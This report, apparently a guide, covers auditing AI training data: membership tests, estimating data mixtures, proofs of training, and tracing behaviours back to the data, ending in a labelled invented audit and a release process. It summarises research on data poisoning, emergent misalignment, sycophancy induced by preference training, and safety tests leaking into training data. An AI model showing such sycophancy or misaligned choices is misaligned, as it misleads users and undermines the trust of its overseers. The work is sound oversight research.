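1. Split each document into passages and calculate several scores for each one. A formula fitted to documents whose status is already known combines these into a single score.
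2. Compare each passage with passages from outside documents to get a p-value, which is small if few outside passages look as suspicious.
3. Average 1 ÷ tan(π × p-value) over the document's passages. A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing, while 0.01 contributes about 32 and 0.001 about 318, so a few well-remembered passages can outweigh many uninformative ones.
4. Compare the document's total with the totals for a separate set of outside documents.

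The last step gives the document its own p-value:

p-value = (1 + outside documents with an equal or higher total) ÷ (1 + all outside documents in the set)

With 99 outside documents, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. An auditor who flags only documents with that p-value will wrongly flag an unused document at most 1% of the time, provided the comparison set is suitable.

The auditor can also test whether a whole collection's scores differ from those of outside documents, or list the documents that the developer probably used. To make the list, Niu and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses the documents' p-values to limit the expected share of false entries. With 100 documents and a limit of 10%, for example, the auditor could list the 20 with the lowest p-values if the highest of those 20 values was 0.02 or less.

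The table gives results for three of their four case studies. The last two columns are for collections of 30 to 100 documents, half of which were in the training data.

| Data and model | AUC | Training documents found at a 1% false-positive rate | Collections detected | Training documents listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, pre-training of Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) | 75.5% | 15.6% | About 75% to 100% | Under 10% |
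| Synthetic web-style text, fine-tuning of Pythia (2.8 billion) | 84.8% | 15.2% | 96.7% to 100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 97.0% | 53.5% | 100% | About 75% |

For the scientific papers, loss alone was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 53%. The full method could reliably detect that a developer had used part of a collection of 100 papers, but could identify few of the papers used. A publisher might therefore have good evidence that a developer used its journals without knowing which articles were used.

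Fine-tuning data was easier to detect, probably because the models had seen it two or ten times. This is encouraging for audits, since small post-training sets can have a large effect on behaviour. But these were ordinary fine-tuning runs on small models, so the results may not hold for reinforcement learning or frontier models.

The error limits depend on the comparison set resembling the unused documents in the collection. When Niu and colleagues filled the medical comparison set with long answers, the share of false entries went above 10% in one test. Their fourth case study treats books published by 2021 as training data and books from 2023 as outside data, so the two groups differ in date. Das and colleagues had already expected this design to be flawed.

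The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which a developer may not provide, and some documents already known to be in or out of the training data. A publisher can prepare a much better comparison set by withholding a random sample of its documents. Someone who writes 1,000 test questions could publish a random 500 and keep the rest private. If a model later assigned clearly higher probabilities to the published half, differences in date or style would be unlikely to explain it.

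### Estimating the data mixture from generated text

Membership tests are poorly suited to checking a claim such as "10% of our data is code". *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) estimates such shares by having the model generate text from neutral prompts and sorting the results with a classifier trained on up to 5,000 example documents per category. The method assumes that a model produces text in each category roughly as often as it saw that category in training.

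The classifier makes mistakes, so they first measure how often it confuses each category with every other. They then correct its counts much as an auditor corrects the count of a single hazard, except that a program has to find the category shares that best fit all the labels at once.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on open models with published data mixtures. They measured overlap, which is 100% for a perfect estimate and falls by half the sum of the absolute errors. The last column below gives the overlap from guessing that all the data was web text.

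| Model | Web text, actual → estimated | Code, actual → estimated | Overlap | Overlap from guessing "all web" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1, 7 billion parameters | 81.6% → 81.6% | 4.5% → 8.3% | 95.1% | 81.6% |
| LLaMA-1, 65 billion | 81.6% → 82.6% | 4.5% → 6.5% | 94.3% | 81.6% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 81.1% → 84.0% | 13.4% → 12.9% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 95.5% → 85.0% | 2.1% → 7.1% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
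| Olmo 3 | 76.9% → 75.4% | 7.1% → 12.4% | 86.4% | 76.9% |
| Amber | 68.5% → 49.7% | 23.3% → 41.6% | 78.9% | 68.5% |

The estimates are good enough to show that web text dominates, but they are less reliable for smaller categories. The method estimated OLMo 2's share of code at more than three times the true figure, and its overall result for that model was worse than the simple guess. For the smallest OLMo model, it put scientific papers at 0.09% when the true figure was 2.3%.

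Finer categories made the errors larger. With 17 categories, overlap fell to between 62% and 66%. With 87 programming languages, it was only 30%, and the method estimated that the coding model StarCoder had seen no Java, although Java made up 13% of its data. Correcting for the classifier's mistakes helped by only one to four percentage points. The choice of prompt mattered much more. Coding prompts reduced the overlap for the smallest OLMo model from 94% to 23%.

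Luo and colleagues also replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a small model's training data with toxic text. They estimated the toxic share at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, respectively, so the method could help an auditor decide which models to examine first. It would be much less useful for a hazard that makes up 0.001% of the data.

The method covers only categories chosen in advance. If an auditor leaves out virology, the classifier has to assign any virology text to another category. Luo and colleagues also warn that post-training can change what a model writes, so an estimate from a finished chatbot may be a poor guide to its pre-training data. An auditor should ask for access to the base model.

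### What memorised text can prove

To check for memorised text, a tester gives the model the beginning of a document and sees whether the model continues it word for word. A long match with distinctive text is very strong evidence that the text was in the training data. For example, a model that wasn't trained on a document has only a one in ten billion chance of guessing a random ten-digit number in it. The tester should turn off web search so that the model cannot look the document up.

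A match proves that the text was present, but not where the developer got it. A newspaper article may have come from another site that copied it, so a developer that says it excluded the newspaper's website could still be telling the truth. To test a claim about a source, the tester should look for text that appears only in that source.

Failing to extract a document from a model doesn't prove that the document wasn't in the training data. Models can learn from text without being able to repeat it, and a developer can block long quotations in a finished product. A model's memorization of a document also fades as training continues. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found that models fit a batch of data unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then gradually shrank.

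Extraction and membership inference can also produce different results. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract an example and how well their membership test worked on it, so an auditor should try both.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues used the temporary improvement in fit to check a developer's records. In their scheme, proof-of-training-data, the developer gives a trusted verifier its data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that the developer says was used just before it was saved. The verifier can also repeat short stretches of training and check whether they produce nearly the same weights.

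A dishonest developer might try to invent a different dataset that produces the same final model. To prevent this, the scheme uses a hash of the dataset to set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one document would change the whole order, so it would no longer match the checkpoints.

The new tests sample 1% of the data and add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any stretches of training that are repeated. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 124 million parameters and checked the memory effect on models with up to a billion parameters.

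The scheme is better at catching large lies than small ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss small additions to the data in a few places, so it could not rule out a few hundred poisoned documents. It does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist until the model generates it. The verifier also has to see the data and weights, although the developer could keep them on a secure machine.

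### Secure computing environments

A secure computing environment is part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded, and an outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how current hardware extends this protection to several connected AI chips.

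*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses such an environment to link a model to its data. The software hashes each training record as the program reads it, so nobody can swap a file between the check and its use. After training, the hardware signs the hashes of the data, settings and finished model. The auditor learns which files produced the model without seeing them.

The same system can sign statistics about a dataset. An auditor and a developer could agree on a program that measures how much of the dataset is code, run it in the secure environment, and use the dataset's hash to link the result to the training run. This would be far more precise than estimating the share of code from the model's output.

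Chantasantitam and colleagues report that their system adds less than 11% overhead to common operations. The overhead can be much larger when a dataset doesn't fit in memory, and one count took 577 minutes instead of 332. They used a single chip to train a 124-million-parameter model from scratch and fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter one, whereas frontier developers use many thousands of chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives an overhead of under 7% for running an 8-billion-parameter model on secure hardware and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one, but those figures do not cover training.

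*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes training large models entirely inside a secure environment as impractical. It proposes fine-tuning on ordinary hardware while recording hashes of the intermediate results, then recomputing selected parts in a secure environment. This requires less secure computation, but the record of an unchecked part could still be false.

The auditor has to trust the hardware maker, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks on the machine out of their analysis. The signed record should start from random weights. Otherwise, the developer could begin with a model it had already trained on undisclosed data.

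### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a mathematical statement without revealing the private information behind it. The developer could publish a commitment, a value that ties the developer to one dataset without disclosing it, then prove that a stated training program turned this dataset into the finished model. The auditor would not need to trust the developer or special hardware.

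Proving every calculation in a training run is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems. The largest model in that comparison was an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, and proving one step of its training took 882 seconds. At that rate, proving a run of 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' main experiment, would take about six months.

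Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the developer uses LoRA to train only a small add-on to the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that producing this kind of proof takes 17 to 31 seconds per step, or about five to nine hours for 1,000 steps. An auditor can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs of a similar process for "billion-parameter models". *ZKPROV* (2025) lets a user check that an answer came from a model fine-tuned on a dataset that an authority such as a hospital has certified.

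Liang and colleagues reached 13 billion parameters by proving something easier, a model's loss on text chosen by the auditor. The developer must commit to the model before the auditor chooses the text. At that size, the main operations took 131 seconds, a total of separate measurements. The proof shows nothing directly about the training data, but it could give a membership test reliable scores from a model that the developer keeps private.

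| Scheme | What it establishes | Reported cost | Largest model in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | The declared data fits the checkpoints, apart from small additions | 1.3% of training compute, plus any repeated training | 1 billion parameters |
| Secure environment | A known program turned particular files into this model | Under 11% for common operations | 124 million for full training, 8 billion for fine-tuning |
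| Zero-knowledge proof of training | As above, without trusting the hardware | 882 seconds per step for the largest fully trained model | 10.1 million for full training, "billion-parameter" for fine-tuning |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | A fixed model has a certain loss on chosen text | 131 seconds for the main operations | 13 billion |

None of these schemes has been demonstrated on a full frontier training run. They also identify files but not the meaning of their contents, so someone still has to search the data for hazards.

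### Matching claims to tests

An auditor should choose a test according to the exact wording of the claim.

| Developer's claim | Strongest test from outside | Strongest test with cooperation | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We excluded this source" | Try to extract text found only there, and run a membership test on a batch of its documents | Search the corpus in a secure environment that also records the training run | The data may include paraphrases, and a failed extraction proves nothing |
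| "This share is code" | Estimate the mixture from the base model's output | Count the code in a secure environment and link the count to the training run | Outside estimates missed by 0.5 to 18 percentage points |
| "We trained on this licensed dataset" | Compare the model's scores on the dataset with its scores on similar documents withheld at random | Proof-of-training-data | The developer may have used other data too |
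| "We fine-tuned only on this dataset" | None that can rule out other data | A zero-knowledge proof or a signed record of the fine-tuning run | The starting model may have learned from other data |
| "The test questions were not in our data" | Try to extract them, and compare published questions with ones withheld at random | Search the corpus for exact and reworded copies | A search can miss reworded or translated questions |
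| "We removed personal information" | Try to extract known personal details, with the people's consent | Run the auditor's own detector over the corpus | The detector may miss details that no pattern describes |

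## Turning audit findings into a release decision

Experiments since 2025 have shown that training data can greatly change a model's behaviour, but that it is hard to tell from the data alone which behaviour will change, or even in which direction. Developers therefore need a way to act on findings whose consequences are uncertain.

### How well data predicts behaviour

Some of the clearest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues saw this with insecure code. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied it with bad career advice in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples, asked it 44 questions ten times each, and had another model judge the answers. About 45% were misaligned. Misaligned answers had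 been very rare before the fine-tuning.

An auditor who found this dataset could have predicted misalignment, but would have struggled to predict how much. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates from 17% to 35% across four models and three other datasets. Deleting part of a bad dataset may achieve little. When Paulo's team removed a random fifth of the career advice, the rate barely changed. About 300 examples were enough to produce roughly the full effect.

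Good data can cause some misalignment too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pre-training text about AI affects a model's alignment. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. They then gave every model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned.

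| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence of a harmful tendency. The fall to 9% is much more impressive, especially since the model also improved on scenarios that the added documents did not cover. The improvement lasted after both models received the same post-training and an instruction to behave well. This model still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data.

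But the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. An auditor who had counted those documents and predicted a less aligned product would have been wrong. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and used simple two-choice questions, so their exact figures may not apply to a frontier model.

### Screening data before training

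In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed predicting the effect of training data from a model's internal activity. A *persona vector* is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. To find one, researchers have a model write some answers that show the trait and some that do not, then subtract the average activity for the second group from the average for the first. They can then score each training example:

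projection difference = *v* · (*a* − *a*′)

Here *v* is the persona vector, *a* is the model's activity on the answer in the training data, and *a*′ is its activity on the answer it would have given by itself. An example with a high score would probably pull the model towards the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this score as a way to catch examples that ordinary content filters miss.

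*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being tested for, as with bad medical advice, but were less reliable for faulty solutions to maths problems. A version that leaves out *a*′, and so needs less computation, did well on a real collection of conversations. A model trained on the safest 5% of the collection followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it, and its harmfulness score was 0.8 instead of 2.3 on a 100-point scale.

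Screening can also reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* applies a related method to about 260,000 pairs of answers that Ai2 published for preference training, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to favour the better answer in each pair. Goodfire's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned. The company found pairs that weakened the model's refusals, and others that made it more likely to write fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills fish. It could only partly correct some faults, such as inventing web links. Goodfire sells this method as a product, so independent tests would be valuable.

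### Tracing a behaviour back to documents

After training, auditors can start with a worrying behaviour and look for the data responsible. Influence functions estimate how the behaviour would change if a document counted slightly more in training:

influence ≈ −*b* · *H*⁻¹ · *g*

The gradient *g* describes how the model's error on the document changes as each weight changes, and *b* describes the same for a measure of the behaviour. *H* describes how the error on the whole training set curves as the weights move, which determines how far the model would shift to fit the document. A positive result means the document promotes the behaviour. To check the estimate, researchers remove the highest-scoring documents, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour weakens.

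Computing this for a whole frontier corpus would take an enormous amount of processing time. Kowal and colleagues took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions, 142 seconds with the projection difference and 57 with the faster version. At those speeds, scoring 10 billion documents for one behaviour would take about 370, 45 and 18 years. A developer could finish the fastest version in a week on 1,000 machines, but a frontier model would run much more slowly than the small models in the experiment. Scoring the data with a small model instead is risky, because Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best for the model that had produced them.

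Exact text matching is far faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds to search 4.6 trillion training tokens for passages that also appear in a model's answer. The paper warns that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. Still, a match may give an auditor a useful place to start.

Tracing is more practical for post-training data. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had made Claude treat details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as real. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines a version of OLMo 2 that began complying with some harmful requests after preference training. The researchers, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, scored all 378,000 preference pairs by comparing the model's internal activity on them with its activity on the unwanted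 answers, which cost about $30 in computing. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and repeating the preference training cut the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on those pairs cut it by 78%, and removing all the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers cut it by 84%.

Other behaviours do not come from a small group of documents. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For most habits, removing the 10% of examples that looked most responsible worked no better than removing a random 10%. Refusal was the main exception. Training on coding problems alone also brought out many of the habits, so the model had probably acquired them before fine-tuning. The same methods did much better when the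 researchers planted a known set of bad examples. Success on planted data is therefore a poor guide to how well these methods work on ordinary behaviours.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case where knowing which models wrote the training answers predicted behaviour better than the answers' content did. Preference training raised Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement from 12% to 32%, although the data contained no clear examples of it. Removing up to 60,000 preference pairs had little effect. In much of the data, the model that wrote the preferred answers was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the one that wrote the rejected answers. Training on that part alone gave a rate of 35%, and training on it with the labels reversed gave 0.6%.

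Tracing is least reliable for reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model to answer one nonsense word with another and recorded which attempts had earned the extra reward. Ranking the training steps by the size of their updates, without considering the behaviour, matched or beat the best tracing method in two of three runs. Tracing the behaviour to individual attempts gave different results from run to run. For this kind of training, auditors would do better to examine the tasks and scoring rules directly.

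### Deciding what to do about a finding

For each finding, an auditor should rate how much harm the problem could do, and estimate separately how likely it is to be in the data and how likely it is to have affected the model. The experiments above are a good reason to keep the two estimates separate, since an auditor can be certain that a dataset is bad and still know little about its effect on the model.

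| Finding | Severity | Usual confidence | Main remedies | Evidence that would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented source | Medium, or high if it is large or part of post-training | High that records are missing, low that the model is affected | Find the supplier, or leave the source out | Outside records that account for the files |
| Suspected poisoning | Critical if the model can act as an agent | Low until someone finds the trigger | Remove the source, retrain the affected stage, limit the agent's permissions | The retrained model ignores the trigger |
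| Leaked safety test | High if the release depends on the test | High for exact copies, lower for reworded ones | Write a new private test | The model passes it |
| Hazardous text that a filter missed | Critical for weapons of mass destruction | High that some remains, medium that the model learned from it | Filter again, test the model, add safeguards | Specialists find that the model gives little useful help |
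| Illegal images or private details | High, whatever the effect on the model | High once people have checked the matches | Remove and, where necessary, report the material | A clean new scan, and failed attempts to extract the details |
| Under-represented language | Medium, or high if safeguards are weaker in it | High for the shortage, medium for its effect | Add good text, rebalance the mixture | Speakers of the language find the answers and refusals acceptable |
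| Faulty scoring rule or teacher model | High | Medium until a comparison run | Remove the tasks or outputs, retrain from an earlier copy | The behaviour disappears on new tasks |

A critical finding should delay release, even if confidence in it is low, until someone has run the test most likely to settle it. A mild finding can usually wait for the next version if the developer discloses it and sets a date for the fix. The auditor and developer should agree on what evidence would resolve a finding before work on the fix begins, because it is too easy to accept a disappointing result after everyone has spent a month on it.

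Removing data is sometimes less effective than adding or correcting it. In Tice's experiment, adding good examples worked better than filtering out text about AI, and Goodfire got better results from correcting labels than from deleting the pairs.

### How the options shrink

Changing the data is easiest before training, but a developer can still change the remaining data partway through. Tice's team added their good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training. After post-training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, almost as low as the 13.2% for a model that had the examples throughout.

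Once pre-training ends, undoing what the model learned from a bad source is expensive. The developer can still repeat post-training, as Goodfire did, if it has kept a copy of the model from before that stage. Goodfire was working on Ai2's models, and Ai2 (2026) attributes the success of that work to having published the individual preference pairs, intermediate copies of the model and training recipes. A closed developer should keep all of these for its auditors.

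Once post-training ends, the developer's remaining options are to train the model further, add safeguards, run more tests, restrict access or delay the release. After release, the developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded.

Each of Tice's small models would cost about $50,000 to train at the $2.50 per chip-hour that Goodfire assumes, and a frontier model costs thousands of times more.

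### An invented audit

The following audit and its results are invented. A developer has trained a model on 20 trillion tokens from 20 billion documents and plans to offer it through its own service in three weeks. Post-training is finished, but the developer has kept a copy of the base model. The auditors report four findings.

The training logs include a folder of 60 million documents with no record of a supplier. The auditors match 42 million of them to public datasets by hash. They read 4,000 of the other 18 million at random and find nothing wrong, but the 18 million could still include as many as 13,500 bad documents, and real experiments have poisoned models with 250. They rate the finding high severity because the model can run commands on a user's computer, though they have little reason to think anyone tampered with the data. Retraining would be out of proportion to the evidence,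 so the developer instead requires a person to approve every command, drops the folder from its next corpus and searches its invoices for the seller. The finding closes if the seller's records account for the 18 million documents and the auditors find no sign of tampering in how the seller collected them.

The second finding concerns a test with 400 harmful requests. The model refused 384 of them, or 96%, and the developer's minimum is 95%. But 120 of the requests also appear in the post-training data, each with a model refusal. The model refused 119 of those and only 265 (94.6%) of the other 280. Reworded copies of test requests in the training data could have inflated even that figure, so the auditors write 400 new requests, and the model refuses 93% of them. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate might just reach 95%, but the developer should have to show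 that it does. The developer repeats post-training with better safety examples. To close the finding, the model must then refuse at least 970 of another 1,000 new requests. A score of 970 would put the true rate between about 96% and 98%.

Third, Tagalog makes up 0.01% of the tokens, about a hundredth of its speakers' share of the world's population. The shortage would normally be a medium finding, but the auditors raise it to high because the model refuses only 78% of harmful requests in Tagalog. The developer will have to wait until the next version to add enough Tagalog text to improve the model's general ability, and it says so publicly. It can fix the refusals now by adding Tagalog safety examples to the new round of post-training. The finding about refusals closes when the model meets the 95% minimum for refusing harmful requests written by native speakers.

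The last finding is about a filter for dangerous research on pathogens. It removed 2 million documents, and a random sample suggests that 19% of them, or 380,000, were hazardous. In a separate test, it caught 380 of 400 known hazardous documents, a recall of 95%. The auditors can estimate how many it missed:

missed = hazardous documents removed × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

This gives an estimate of 20,000 documents. Because the recall test was small, the number could easily be from 13,000 to 31,000, or higher if the known documents were unusually easy to recognise. If each is 10,000 tokens long, 20,000 documents are only 0.001% of the corpus but still contain 200 million tokens about dangerous pathogens.

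Searching the training data further can't show what the model learned from those documents, so the auditors ask for a trial in which biologists compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. The trial takes seven weeks and delays the release by a month. Meanwhile, the developer adds a classifier that blocks questions on the subject and decides not to publish the weights. The finding is closed if the model gives no meaningful help beyond what a search engine provides. If it does, the developer must either show that the classifier withstands expert attempts to get around it or not release the model.

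The trial and the other tests have to use the model from the new round of post-training, because more training can change behaviour that passed earlier tests. The auditors also check the new safety examples for copies of their private test questions.

### What the report contains and who signs it

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. It would explain why its makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what it is suitable for. Datasheets are a good starting point for an audit, but they are written by the dataset's own makers and don't lead to a decision about a particular model.

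An audit report should let another specialist repeat the work and let an executive see what remains unresolved. It needs to include:

- the version of the corpus, with its hashes and the stages of training it covers
- the data and records that the auditors could not examine, and why
- the sample sizes, search methods and error rates behind each result
- every finding, with its severity, both confidence ratings, the remedy and the closing evidence
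- any remedy that the developer rejected, with its reasons
- disagreements among the auditors

Three people should sign the record of the release decision. The lead auditor signs the findings, and the head of the data team confirms that the auditors received complete records. The executive who approves the release signs for each unresolved risk by name, so that nobody can later claim not to have known about it. The auditor should not approve the release, because that would give the auditor a stake in defending it.

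*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could organise this kind of work. An internal audit team is independent of the managers it checks because it reports directly to the board. The company can employ the whole team, outsource the work, or have its own chief auditor bring in outside specialists. Using in-house staff makes leaks less likely but raises more doubts about independence. The mixed arrangement seems best for training data, since employees can handle the most sensitive files while outsiders check their methods and choose some of the samples.

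Gomez's team also distinguishes audits of models from audits of the systems around them and of the company's governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but that evidence goes out of date fastest. An internal audit team could therefore leave most of the classification and sampling to data specialists and check whether the company followed its own rules, for instance whether someone with the proper authority approved each waiver.

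An independent audit requires more than a reporting line to the board. The auditors should choose their own samples and should not have built the filters they are testing. Their pay and future contracts should not depend on the release date. The board should receive the auditors' text without the developer's edits.

### Whether the effort belongs in model evaluation instead

Because skilled safety staff are scarce, there is a strong argument for having them test models rather than read training data. A search of Olmo 3's preference data would not have found the source of its sycophancy, but a simple test of the finished model revealed the problem. In Tice's experiment, the content of the data was misleading. Testing also works whatever the cause of a behaviour, including causes no auditor would recognise.

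The argument is right about how to divide most of the effort. If a developer has to choose between measuring its web text more exactly and running a good trial of whether its model helps people make weapons, it should run the trial. But some audit work, such as searching for leaked test questions, protects the evaluations. An evaluation can also show that a model has a fault without showing how to avoid it in the next model.

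Many of the most useful checks are fairly cheap. Goodfire's $30 search covered an entire preference dataset, though the researchers first had to know which behaviour to look for. Even a small team should search the corpus for its safety tests, record which models wrote its post-training data, inspect its scoring rules and scan for known illegal images.
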